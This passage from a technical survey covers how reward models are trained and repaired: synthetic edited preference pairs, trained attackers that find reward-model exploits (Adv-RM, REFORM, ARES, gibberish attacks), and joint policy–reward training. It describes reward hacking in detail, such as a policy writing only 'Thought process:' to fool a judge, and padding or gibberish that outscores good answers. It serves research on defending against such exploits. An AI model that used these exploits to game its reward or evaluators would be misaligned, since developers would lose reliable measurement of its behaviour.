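$$\hat y^{(n)} = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \hat y^{(i)}\right)$$

Suppose five verdicts favor the second response and three favor the first, for an average of 0.25. If two of the three earlier labels favored the first response, their average is −0.33. The sum of the two averages is negative, so the earlier labels outweigh the current majority. A pair whose sum is zero has no effect in that round.

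Reinforcement learning then rewards verdicts that match the label and penalizes those that don't. Matching verdicts earn a small extra reward if their critiques resemble the others, as measured by a separate embedding model. Pseudo-label accuracy rose from 80.3% to 91.5% over training.

With the full method, the average accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on five benchmarks rose from 70.9% to 73.5%. Training on human labels gave 72.5%, and a simpler method that used only the current majority vote gave 71.7%. When Liang and colleagues removed the record of earlier labels from the full method, the average fell to 70.4%, slightly below the initial 70.9%. This suggests that a model learning from its own latest labels also needs a more stable signal. Its earlier labels can provide one, but they come from the same model, so a bias present from the start can persist.

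Liang and colleagues describe ConsistRM as training without human annotations, but they used human labels to help choose its training data. They started with HelpSteer3, a dataset of human comparisons, and removed every pair that the model judged correctly in all eight attempts. A developer without labels could not apply that filter. The pairs also came from a fixed dataset rather than a policy in training, and the experiments measured benchmark accuracy, not the quality of a policy trained with the improved model.

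Part of the improvement came from reducing position bias, the tendency to change a verdict when the two responses swap places. In a RewardBench test with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a verdict counted as correct only if the model gave it in both orders. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 74.2%, compared with 71.4% after training on human labels. A standard reward model scores each response separately, so it has no position bias and might gain less from this kind of training.

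## Can preference pairs be made by damaging or editing responses?

A developer who changes a response in a known way can often use the change to label which version is better, without asking a person or a model. The original is better than a damaged version, and a reworded version should be about as good as the original. In self-training, the labels come from the reward model's own scores instead.

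Reward models trained on pairs made by damaging or editing responses usually do better on benchmarks and resist some simple exploits. But nearly all of the experiments edited old responses, and editing the current policy's outputs brought no gain in the one direct test.

### Two edits of one policy output

Suppose a policy answers the question "Why does bread rise?" with "Great question! Yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps." The reward model gives this answer a score of 1.2. A developer makes two edits:

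- A worsening edit changes "carbon dioxide" to "oxygen". The new version scores 1.0, and the original wins the pair.
- A neutral edit deletes "Great question!" The new version scores 0.7, and the pair is a tie.

For the first pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.60, and training widens the gap of 0.2. The second pair needs a loss for ties, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores:

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

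This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. The gap of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.72, so training shrinks the gap.

The first pair trains the reward model to lower the score for naming the wrong gas, and the second trains it to give no extra reward for the compliment. The first pair cannot remove the bonus for the compliment, because both versions contain it and the bonus cancels out of the difference. Damaging a policy's outputs therefore doesn't correct an exploit unless some edit targets it. The tie label also depends on the developer's judgment that the compliment is worthless, and it is wrong if users like the compliment.

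### Borrowing responses from other prompts

The method that takes the least work leaves the text of the responses unchanged. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) combines the chosen and rejected responses to one prompt with those to two other prompts, picked at random. The six responses form 15 pairs, one of which is the original comparison. Eight pairs match an on-topic response with an off-topic one, and the on-topic response is labeled the winner. The other six match two off-topic responses and are labeled ties.

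In the original 700,000 comparisons, the chosen response was longer about 60% of the time. In the new pairs, long and heavily formatted responses are about as likely to lose as to win, so length and formatting predict the label less well.

Most of the new pairs were too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept the pairs whose predicted preference was at least 0.2 away from the label. Judging from their totals, only about 35% passed. Bukharin and colleagues also found that their reward model made no errors on off-topic responses to 128 test prompts.

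With Gemma 2 9B as the reward model, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on the harder chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. The researchers then used each reward model to rank Gemma's own responses and trained Gemma on those rankings with DPO. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the average response length fell from 2,416 to 1,723 characters.

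Much of that gain may come from correcting a preference for length. ODIN, a method that separates length from quality inside the reward model, reached 48.3% in the same test. The tie pairs contributed little, since the win rate without them was 51.7%.

Liu and colleagues argue that their pairs remove the influence of every feature that doesn't depend on the prompt. But a reward model could fit all the new labels by rewarding relevance and adding a bonus for length only when the response is on topic. It would still score off-topic responses equally and on-topic ones higher. Because a policy's responses are nearly always on topic, padding them could still raise their reward. The new labels don't prevent a reward model from learning this rule, though the shorter responses after DPO suggest that theirs did not fully learn it.

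### Changing one quality at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, introduced Crome, which uses a language model to make more precise edits:

1. The language model lists attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality or relevance.
2. It rewrites a weak answer to improve one attribute, or a strong answer to worsen one. The better version wins each pair.
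3. Crome places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and Crome keeps those that it gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. A new reward model trains on the original comparisons and the remaining pairs.

Step 3 deals with side effects of the rewriting. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so training on the pair from step 2 rewards both changes. Step 3 puts the two versions under an unrelated question, where the clearer one is no more useful than the other, and labels them a tie. This teaches the reward model to ignore the difference in length. As with RRM, however, the model could learn to ignore length only when answers are off-topic.

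Srivastava and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to edit responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for a Gemma 2 9B reward model that scores each response separately.

| Training data | Average | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| With RRM pairs | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| With Crome pairs | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

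Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety questions, and RRM did better on the harder chat questions.

The team also used the reward models to pick the best of N responses and had GPT-4 compare the picks. Crome won 28% of comparisons against an ordinary reward model and lost 14% at N = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at N = 32. The rest were ties. Srivastava and colleagues take the consistent gains as a sign that Crome is robust to rare flaws that appear only in large samples. But excluding ties, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons at every N, so its advantage did not grow as N increased.

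Some of the benefit may come from the editing model's knowledge. In a version of the reward model that reads both responses together, the gain over ordinary training fell from 6.6 points to 4.5 when Gemma 3 27B replaced Gemini as the editor. The editor's preferences can also enter the labels, because the editor determines which attributes matter and what counts as an improvement.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* also includes a theorem that the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. The theorem assumes that each edit changes exactly one quality attribute and no irrelevant features. Edits to clarity also change length, which breaks that assumption.

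*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of irrelevant features and Crome as strengthening the influence of relevant ones. Crome's own ablation suggests that it needs to do both, because every version with some kind of tie pair did better than the version trained only on quality edits.

### Rewording a response

Reward models can be sensitive to changes that should not matter. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench that should not change which response is better, including paraphrases, typos and extra punctuation. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

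As a remedy, the team trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset with ratings for individual responses, and had Llama 3 70B write the paraphrases. For a response $y$ with rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde y$, the loss is

$$L = \big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + 10\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

If the two versions score 1.2 and 1.0, the second term adds 10 × 0.2², or 0.4.

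| RewardBench category | Ordinary training: original / transformed | Paraphrase training: original / transformed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% / 54.1% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

Paraphrase training raised accuracy on transformed text in three of the four categories, but lowered it on the original text in all of them. Wu and colleagues consider the transformed text a better guide to real use, because a reward model may have overfitted to the original benchmark. The training also helped with changes unlike paraphrasing, such as added text that the model is told to ignore. On paraphrases themselves, the loss of accuracy shrank from 5.0 points to 1.4 for chat but grew from 4.9 to 5.5 for reasoning.

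When the reward models picked the best of 64 responses or chose responses for fine-tuning, the paraphrase-trained one led to better outputs, which won up to 59% of comparisons. The judge was Llama 3 70B, which also wrote the paraphrases, so some of its preference could be for its own style. Wu and colleagues checked a few paraphrases by hand and found them reasonable, but they cannot guarantee that every paraphrase keeps the original meaning. A paraphrase that drops a necessary caveat would train the reward model to give the caveat no value.

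### Cutting an answer short

Truncating a solution to its opening sentence can produce a safer label, because that sentence rarely contains the answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used truncation in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* after a training run collapsed. A language model was judging whether the policy's answers matched reference answers, and the policy learned to write only phrases such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge kept marking correct.

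The team took 20,000 questions from an existing training set, used GPT-4o-mini to solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. They labeled these sentences incorrect, added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned a new judge. The table shows how often judges accepted ten empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, across five sets of questions.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest acceptance |
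|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Same 7B model, trained on ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Same 7B model, trained with truncated answers too | 0.1% | 2.9% |

None of the truncated sentences matched the ten test responses, so what the model learned also applied to new phrases. But ordinary training had already removed most of the problem, and truncation mainly helped with the worst remaining cases. Agreement with human judges barely changed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.90 with truncated answers and 0.91 without.

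The edits targeted a fault that the researchers had already seen. Zhao and colleagues note that the edits covered only phrases that open a solution, while a policy might also learn to imitate reflection or checking near the end. Truncation also suits this setting better than most because the judge decides whether an answer is correct. An ordinary reward model trained to prefer full answers to truncated ones could just learn to prefer longer answers.

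### How the choice of edits shapes the reward

Li and colleagues, whose retrained caption scorer lost benchmark accuracy but picked better captions, began with a reward model trained entirely on edits. It consists of one linear layer on top of a frozen vision-language model, and it learns to score a web caption above a damaged copy. Their set of 15,000 pairs contained five kinds of damage:

- 50% changed a color, number, size or spatial word, such as "red fence" to "blue fence".
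- 15% changed every such word in the caption.
- 17% replaced the end of the caption with the end of another one.
- 10% shuffled the sentences and dropped about 30% of them.
- 8% replaced the whole caption with one for a different image.

Simple text operations make these edits, so a set of 22,000 pairs takes ten seconds to build on one processor core. Under idealized conditions, and leaving out the small share of terms that compare a caption with its own damaged copy, the best possible score is

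$$s^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C$$

Here $x$ is the image and prompt, $p$ the distribution of original captions, $q$ the distribution of damaged ones, $C$ a constant and $\beta$ a scaling factor in the training loss. With $\beta$ at 1, a caption four times as likely among the originals as among the damaged ones gets a bonus of ln 4, or about 1.39. The score is therefore higher for captions that look less like damaged text, which is useful only if the policy's errors resemble the damage.

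A reward model trained only on pairs whose rejected caption came from another image ranked 99% of such pairs correctly, but its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench was 55.9%, slightly below the 56.3% of an untrained model. Training on edited captions of the same image instead gave 58.2%. A mismatched caption is easy to detect by topic, so the reward model can learn to reject it without checking details.

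The choice of which damaged responses to train on also affects what a reward model does well. Li and colleagues ranked damaged captions by how much the edit affected the output of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They trained one reward model on the quarter with the largest effect and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the main benchmark categories, but differed more on a second benchmark, where one scored 72.0% at detecting hallucinations and 63.4% at reasoning, while the other scored 78.4% and 56.8%. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, so the ranking also partly reflects where in the caption the edit fell.

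Training on the same kinds of damaged responses did not consistently make reward models favor longer or shorter responses. On one group of benchmark pairs, longer responses tended to score lower with a reward model built on a 2-billion-parameter network (correlation −0.57) and higher with one built on an 8-billion-parameter network (+0.44).

A reward model can also learn to recognize how the rejected text was produced instead of what is wrong with it. Li and colleagues paired human captions with the policy's captions and always labeled the human one as better. The resulting model learned to tell human writing from machine writing. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and picked captions with more hallucinations than random selection did.

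The word-level edits largely avoided this problem. The smaller reward model scored an original caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but above a copy with a harmless, truthful edit only 51% of the time, so it was not simply detecting edits. However, its ability to detect planted errors did not help it choose the most truthful of 16 captions written by the policy. One planted error often changed the score by less than the ordinary variation among those captions.

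### Editing what the policy writes now

Most of these methods never edit an output of the current policy:

| Method | Text used for the new pairs | From the current policy? |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Responses in old comparisons | No |
| Crome | Edited responses from old comparisons | No |
| Paraphrase training | Paraphrased responses from a rated dataset | No |
| Truncated answers | GPT-4o-mini's solutions to old questions | No |
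| Caption damage | Edited web captions | No |
| Self-corruption, tested by Li and colleagues | Edited captions from the policy | Yes |
| Retraining loop of Li and colleagues | Unedited candidates from the policy | Yes |

In the self-corruption test, each pair consisted of the policy's caption, labeled as preferred, and a damaged copy of it. The resulting reward model scored 68.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, the same as one trained on damaged web captions. When it chose among 16 of the policy's captions, the ones it picked contained about as many hallucinations as captions picked at random. The bread example suggests this may be because any error already in the policy's caption appears in both versions, so the reward model doesn't learn from the pair to penalize it.

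Li and colleagues' retraining loop did better by comparing the policy's candidates with one another. It pairs candidates that passed an automatic check with candidates that failed for the same prompt, so it works only where such checks exist. Besides captions, the pairs included answers to questions, which were checked against known solutions. A single run of the loop, with 3,462 pairs, reduced hallucinated captions by 4.1 points even on a second set of captioning prompts left out of training. In a similar test with generated images, the retrained reward model's choices passed an automatic check 5.4 points more often than random choices did.

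The benefit for a policy in training is less clear. One round of DPO on pairs labeled by the checks reduced the share of the policy's captions that mentioned absent objects from 44.6% to 41.4%, but training on randomly labeled pairs of the policy's own captions reduced it to 41.2%.

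## Can a trained attacker find exploits before the policy does?

An edit corrects an exploit only if the developer thought to include that edit. Adv-RM (Bukharin et al.) instead trains a separate language model, the attacker, to find bad responses that a reward model scores highly. Adv-RM then retrains the reward model with those responses marked as rejected, before the real policy starts training.

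The attacker finds serious errors on nearly every prompt, and policies can train against a repaired reward model two to three times as long before training stops helping. But the attacker misses exploits that work on both reward models it relies on. In later experiments with similar repairs, policies and attackers kept finding new exploits.

### Training the attacker

Adv-RM uses two reward models, a target and a second model for comparison, and rescales their scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker starts from the SFT model and trains with RLOO, as the policy does, but with a different reward:

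$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the target's score and $r_2$ the second model's. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for SFT responses to the same prompt. The weight $\lambda$ was 8, 10 or 12, and $C$ is a penalty of 25, meant to make missing the threshold worse than passing it.

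Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. A response that the target scores at 1.2 and the second model at −1.5 earns 1.2 + 15, or 16.2. If both models score a response highly, at 1.2 and 1.0, it earns −8.8. If the target scores it at −0.3, it earns −25.3. The attacker gains far more by lowering the second model's score than by raising the target's. In effect, the reward favors the response that the second model scores lowest among those that the target still scores above average.

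After training, a filter keeps an attack only if the target scores it above the threshold and its value of $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for SFT responses. If that value were normally distributed among SFT responses, only 2.5% of them would meet the second condition.

Bukharin and colleagues tested their method with parts of the design removed. With the full method, 92.9% of attacks on training prompts met the strict standard described earlier (an above-average target score and a very low gold score). The success rate fell to 73.3% without the filter and to 16.4% when both reward models had equal weight. Without the threshold it fell to zero, probably because the attacker could then get its reward from text that both models scored low.

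### What the attacker found

On held-out prompts in the synthetic setup, the attacker's strict success rate was 100%. The attacker had four tries at each prompt, and the researchers kept the one on which the two reward models disagreed most, without using the gold model to choose.

For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy for three times the optimal duration. Only 1.3% of its attacks met the strict standard. Its responses often had quirks such as excessive formatting but were not necessarily worse than the SFT model's. The attacker therefore finds much worse errors than an ordinary policy does, and possibly different ones. Fixing those errors helps only if it also removes exploits that the policy would reach.

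The team also attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. The table shows how often each judge agreed that the attacker's response was worse than a response the reward model had scored lower.

| Target | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
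| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | Missing punctuation |

The human figures come from only about 50 pairs per target, too few to distinguish 79% from 83%. Llama 405B's 24% may mean that the attacks fooled the judge too.

Attacks on other reward models worked weakly against the Skywork model, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work against the other. So an attacker trained on one reward model is a poor test of another, even a retrained version of the same model.

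### Labeling an attack without a person

Each attack became the rejected response in a new preference pair. The preferred response came from the SFT model and had to score above the SFT average for that prompt on the target reward model. The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then trained a new attacker against it and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attacks no longer succeeded.

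These labels contradict the target's own ranking. Suppose the target scores an attack at 2.0 and the SFT response at 0.8. Self-training would label the attack as preferred, but Adv-RM labels it as rejected. The Bradley-Terry loss is then 1.46, and training strongly pushes the target to reverse its ranking. The second reward model provides the information needed for this correction.

The label is usually right because the preferred response is of at least ordinary quality, while the second model scores the attack far below an ordinary response, and disagreement that large tends to accompany a low gold reward. In the synthetic setup, the label matched the gold model's preference for 99.3% of attacks on training prompts. RLP-SPG's pseudo-labels were right 59% of the time. The human judgments in the table suggest lower accuracy for real reward models, between about 79% and 100%.

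The method fails when both reward models make the same mistake. If the target scores a padded answer at 2.0 and the second model scores it at 1.8, the attacker's reward is 2.0 − 10 × 1.8, or −16, so it learns to avoid padding. Finding no padded answers is therefore not evidence that the target scores padding correctly. In the synthetic tests, the two models trained on the same labels, so they probably shared any errors from those labels. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) attribute Adv-RM's weaker results on flattery and code gaming to shared biases.

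The label is also wrong when an unusual response is good. Suppose a user asks why a program crashes, and the response asks for the error message. If clarifying questions were rare in the labeled data, the target might rightly score this response highly while the second model scores it very low. Adv-RM would then train the target to reject it. Disagreement between the reward models doesn't show which one is mistaken, so the method relies on the assumption that strange text is usually bad. This assumption is safe for gibberish but riskier when the policy has learned something new and useful.

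A developer who could afford a few labels might have people check the attacks. At the 25 cents per pair that the AlpacaFarm team paid, checking 1,000 pairs would cost about $250, which is little compared with the cost of the search.

### What the repair achieves and costs

In the synthetic setup, the repaired reward model raised the policy's best gold reward only slightly. Its main benefit was that gold reward fell much less with further training. With real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting model, according to judge models, for two to three times as many steps as it did with an ordinary reward model. This is the best evidence that the attacker's exploits overlap with those the policy would find.

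RRM, which borrows responses from other prompts, was also a strong baseline, though its training was less stable. It can be combined with Adv-RM. Neither result measures how often the repaired model ranks the policy's own samples correctly, so Adv-RM's recovered share is unknown.

RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy rose on harder chat questions, from 61.2% to 64.0%, but fell on ordinary chat, from 97.2% to 96.1%. The researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which training checkpoint to keep, so the benchmark was not an independent test.

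Policies did best when the reward model was trained on about 1,000 added attack pairs, and did worse when it was trained on more. The team suspects that the attacks are too alike, so a reward model trained on many of them overfits. A third round of attack and repair brought almost no further gain.

Training one reward model and one policy the ordinary way took 224 A100 GPU-hours, and Adv-RM with two rounds took 672. Each round adds 192 hours to train an attacker, as many as the policy takes, and 32 hours to train a new reward model.

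### Searching without training an attacker

REFORM avoids that cost by using the reward model to steer text generation directly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, first train a "misaligned" policy on the human comparisons with every label flipped, so that it writes responses people would reject. At each step, they take that policy's $k$ most likely next tokens, $V_k$, and choose the one that maximizes

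$$r(x, y_{<i}, v) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $v$ is a candidate token and $\pi^-$ is the misaligned policy. The first term favors tokens that raise the reward, and the second keeps the text fluent and typical of a bad response. The result should be a bad answer with a high score. REFORM also searches for the opposite error, a good answer with a low score, by steering a normally trained policy towards low scores.

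The label therefore depends on which policy wrote the text, so the method doesn't need a second reward model. This labeling suits the two safety datasets in the experiments, where harmful and harmless answers are fairly distinct. It would be less reliable for helpfulness, because a policy trained on flipped labels can still write a useful answer.

REFORM creates variants for only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently, since earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence training. It keeps only the variants that reverse the reward model's ranking. The table compares the size of the resulting training sets with RRM's and gives accuracy on unmodified test pairs.

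| Dataset | Original pairs | Pairs with REFORM | Pairs with RRM | Accuracy before | Accuracy with REFORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful-Harmless | 42,537 | 46,790 | 340,296 | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 591,256 | 68.75% | 67.01% |

Each test set had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance. Accuracy generally fell less with REFORM than with ordinary training or RRM when the researchers padded test answers or repeated or misspelled harmful words, but not when they capitalized harmful words. Policies trained with the repaired model were about as good as before or slightly less harmful, but the PPO runs used early stopping, so they are a weak test of overoptimization.

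REFORM found good answers with wrongly low scores more effectively than random edits or prompts based on known attributes did. It was only about as effective as those simpler methods at finding bad answers with wrongly high scores, which are the ones that matter for exploits. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that the repaired model is universally robust, and they note that generating every possible failure may be infeasible.

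A third way to search for exploits is to explain individual scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 pairs scored by one reward model and summarized them as six suspected biases. It then rewrote responses to contain those biases and fine-tuned three reward models on the results, which improved them on two bias benchmarks with little loss of general ability.

### Labels from answer keys and safety rules

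An attacker does not need a second reward model if there is another way to show that its output is wrong. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train an attacker to corrupt single steps in mathematical solutions. A rule-based check compares each altered step with a reference solution. The attacker earns 1 point if the step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, earns nothing if the reward model catches the error, and loses 1 point if the step is still correct.

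The researchers then used the trained reward model to guide other language models as they solved problems. Average accuracy was 3.4 points higher than with the best competing reward model, and the gain reached 5.3 points on problems unlike the training data. The check relies on similarity to the reference, so it could still mislabel a correct step that differs from it.

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for prompts as well as responses that expose safety failures. A language model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a harmful request that looks legitimate, then writes one harmful and one safe answer. Combinations that expose a failure become more likely in later attempts. Harmful answers that fool the reward model become rejected examples in its training data, and the policy then trains against the repaired reward model.

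ARES raised the share of safe responses on the benchmark HarmBench from 75% to 95%, starting from a policy trained only for helpfulness. Existing safety data raised it to 88%. Repairing the reward model appears to matter, since training only the policy, with 3,000 ARES prompts and the original reward model, gave 86%, while repairing both with 2,000 samples gave 91%. But the share of requests wrongly refused also rose, from 7% to 10%. One pass took about 13 hours on eight GPUs.

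A second search found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. That rate includes both policy and reward model failures, so it doesn't isolate the reward model's improvement. The search also used the same kinds of attack as before. Liang and colleagues note that ARES covers only single-turn text and was not designed to stop specialized techniques such as adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens optimized to defeat a model's safeguards.

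### When the attack stops working

An attack's success rate depends on the attacker's methods and persistence as well as on the reward model. Adv-RM's attacks stop succeeding after two rounds, which shows that the repaired reward model resists that search. The model may still have exploits that this search cannot find.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested how well training against one attack protects against others. They note that nobody had tested Adv-RM's repaired models against standard attacks, and they used training methods other than Adv-RM's. Most of their attacks edit a rejected response until it outscores the chosen one, for up to 512 steps. The last attack in the table inserts an unrelated sentence into a good response and succeeds if the score rises. Numbers in parentheses are average steps, with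 failed attacks counted as 512.

| Attack | Ordinary reward model | Trained against token swaps | Trained against several attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 93.3% (98) | 73.7% (226) | 62.7% (276) |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3% (94) | 68.3% (258) | 64.7% (272) |
| Word swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (76) | 97.0% (83) |
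| Inserted sentence | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.03% |

Training against gradient-guided swaps also helped against simple edits, but hardly reduced the success of swaps proposed by a language model. Even the combined training only slowed that attack. Tamber and colleagues found that giving an attack fewer steps can make a reward model seem much more robust than it is.

Partial robustness still helped in policy training. With an 8-billion-parameter model and the weaker KL penalty, the policy trained on the more robust reward model won 46.3% of comparisons against the policy trained on the ordinary one and lost 42.6%. It also stayed closer to its starting point.

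Adv-RM's attacker searches the kinds of text that a language model can readily learn to write. To search beyond them, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, replaced each token their attacker wrote with a different one before scoring, and trained the attacker only on the resulting scores. They attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. When a fixed random shuffle of the vocabulary determined the replacements, all 800 test outputs were gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. These outputs scored 43.8 on average, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers and −3.4 for random tokens.

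Zhang and colleagues did not attack a model repaired with Adv-RM, and an ordinary policy would be unlikely to discover such strings. Before training, only about 1% of the shuffled outputs beat GPT-5. Still, the result shows that a reward model with a top benchmark score can make enormous errors on inputs that rarely occur in ordinary text.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tests this more directly. The researchers took exploits that a policy had developed during training, built about 15,000 preference pairs to counter them, and added these to 30,000 original examples. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test data. When a policy was trained against it, scores on MindEval, a separate evaluation, again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Correcting the known exploits did not prevent overoptimization,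 even though they came from a real policy.

Repeated repair can still help. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), an attacker searched for answers that exploited written grading rubrics, and the system added criteria to block them. When the attacker tried again, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. Further repair rounds raised the rubrics' accuracy from 50.6% to 53.3%. On the tasks where the attacker had found exploits, the honest answer outscored the exploit 33% of the time after repair, up from 0.1%.

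## What happens when the policy and reward model train against each other?

Adv-RM trains a separate attacker and repairs the reward model before the policy starts training. In joint training, the policy takes the attacker's place. The reward model trains on the policy's latest outputs, the policy trains against the new scores, and the cycle repeats.

In mathematics, where a rule can check answers, joint training prevented a collapse that occurred with a frozen reward model. The gains were smaller in open-ended chat. Most of these methods rely on a source of judgment outside the two models, such as human comparisons or trusted answers. In two tests, the reward model failed when it no longer learned from labeled comparisons, although one test kept its reference answers. Almost no experiments checked an updated reward model on fresh policy samples.

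### Ranking reference answers above the policy's

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Preference Optimization*, describe the training as a game. The policy tries to raise its average score, while the reward model tries to score trusted reference answers above the policy's answers:

$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{reference}}[r(x,a)]$$

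Each side also has a constraint. The policy must stay close to its starting model in KL divergence, and the reward model's predicted preferences must stay close to the human comparisons. The method, called APO, works as follows:

1. Collect a reference answer to each prompt in the reward model's training set.
2. Sample an answer to each of the same prompts from the current policy.
3. Train a reward model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on both the reference answers paired with policy samples and the old human comparisons.
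4. Freeze the reward model and train the policy for one epoch on other prompts.
5. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

The loss in step 3 replaces the raw difference in scores with the Bradley-Terry loss, which made training more stable:

$$L = L_{\text{BT}}(\text{reference} \succ \text{policy sample}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{BT}}(\text{human comparisons})$$

APO needs no new comparisons, but it does need reference answers, and a good answer costs more than a comparison. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write the answers for 20,000 prompts from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with DPO or similar methods rather than PPO.

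On held-out human comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 66.7% after one epoch and 67.6% after three. More training on the old comparisons alone raised it only to 63.5%, so most of the gain came from the new pairs. A reward model trained on human comparisons for all 86,000 prompts in the dataset reached 72.3%, so APO achieved about half of the gain from those extra labels. However, the test pairs came from the original dataset, and Cheng and colleagues report no accuracy on fresh policy samples, so it is unknown how much of the gain APO would achieve on those.

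Using the APO reward model raised the DPO policy's win rate against its SFT model from 68.9% to 74.2%. With rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the policy on its highest-scoring responses, the win rate rose only from 35.8% to 36.4%, although the advantage in average score widened over three epochs. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and judged the responses, so some of the improvement may be a shift towards GPT-4's style. Human judges also favored APO on a sample of 100 prompts.

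A developer with reference answers could simply fine-tune the policy on them. A separate reward model gave this approach an average score of 1.70, compared with 1.92 for ordinary DPO and 2.09 for DPO with APO. The fairest comparison for APO would be fine-tuning on the reference answers followed by ordinary DPO, because it would use the same information.

### One round with three responses

Suppose a policy can give three responses to a prompt: the reference answer, a plain but correct answer, and an exploit that pads the answer with invented details. With a KL penalty coefficient of 1, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\text{score}}$. The reward model then takes one gradient step of size 2 on pairs that rank the reference answer above the policy's samples. For simplicity, each score can change independently, and there are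 no human comparisons.

| Response | Starting share | Old score | Share after policy update | New score | Share after next policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 20% | 1.00 | 18% | 1.97 | 49% |
| Plain answer | 60% | 0.50 | 33% | 0.25 | 26% |
| Exploit | 20% | 2.00 | 49% | 1.28 | 25% |

The policy first increases the exploit from 20% to 49% of its responses. The reward update then lowers the exploit's score by 0.72 and the plain answer's by 0.25. The exploit's score falls more because the exploit is more common and had outscored the reference answer. On its next update, the policy moves mostly to the reference answer.

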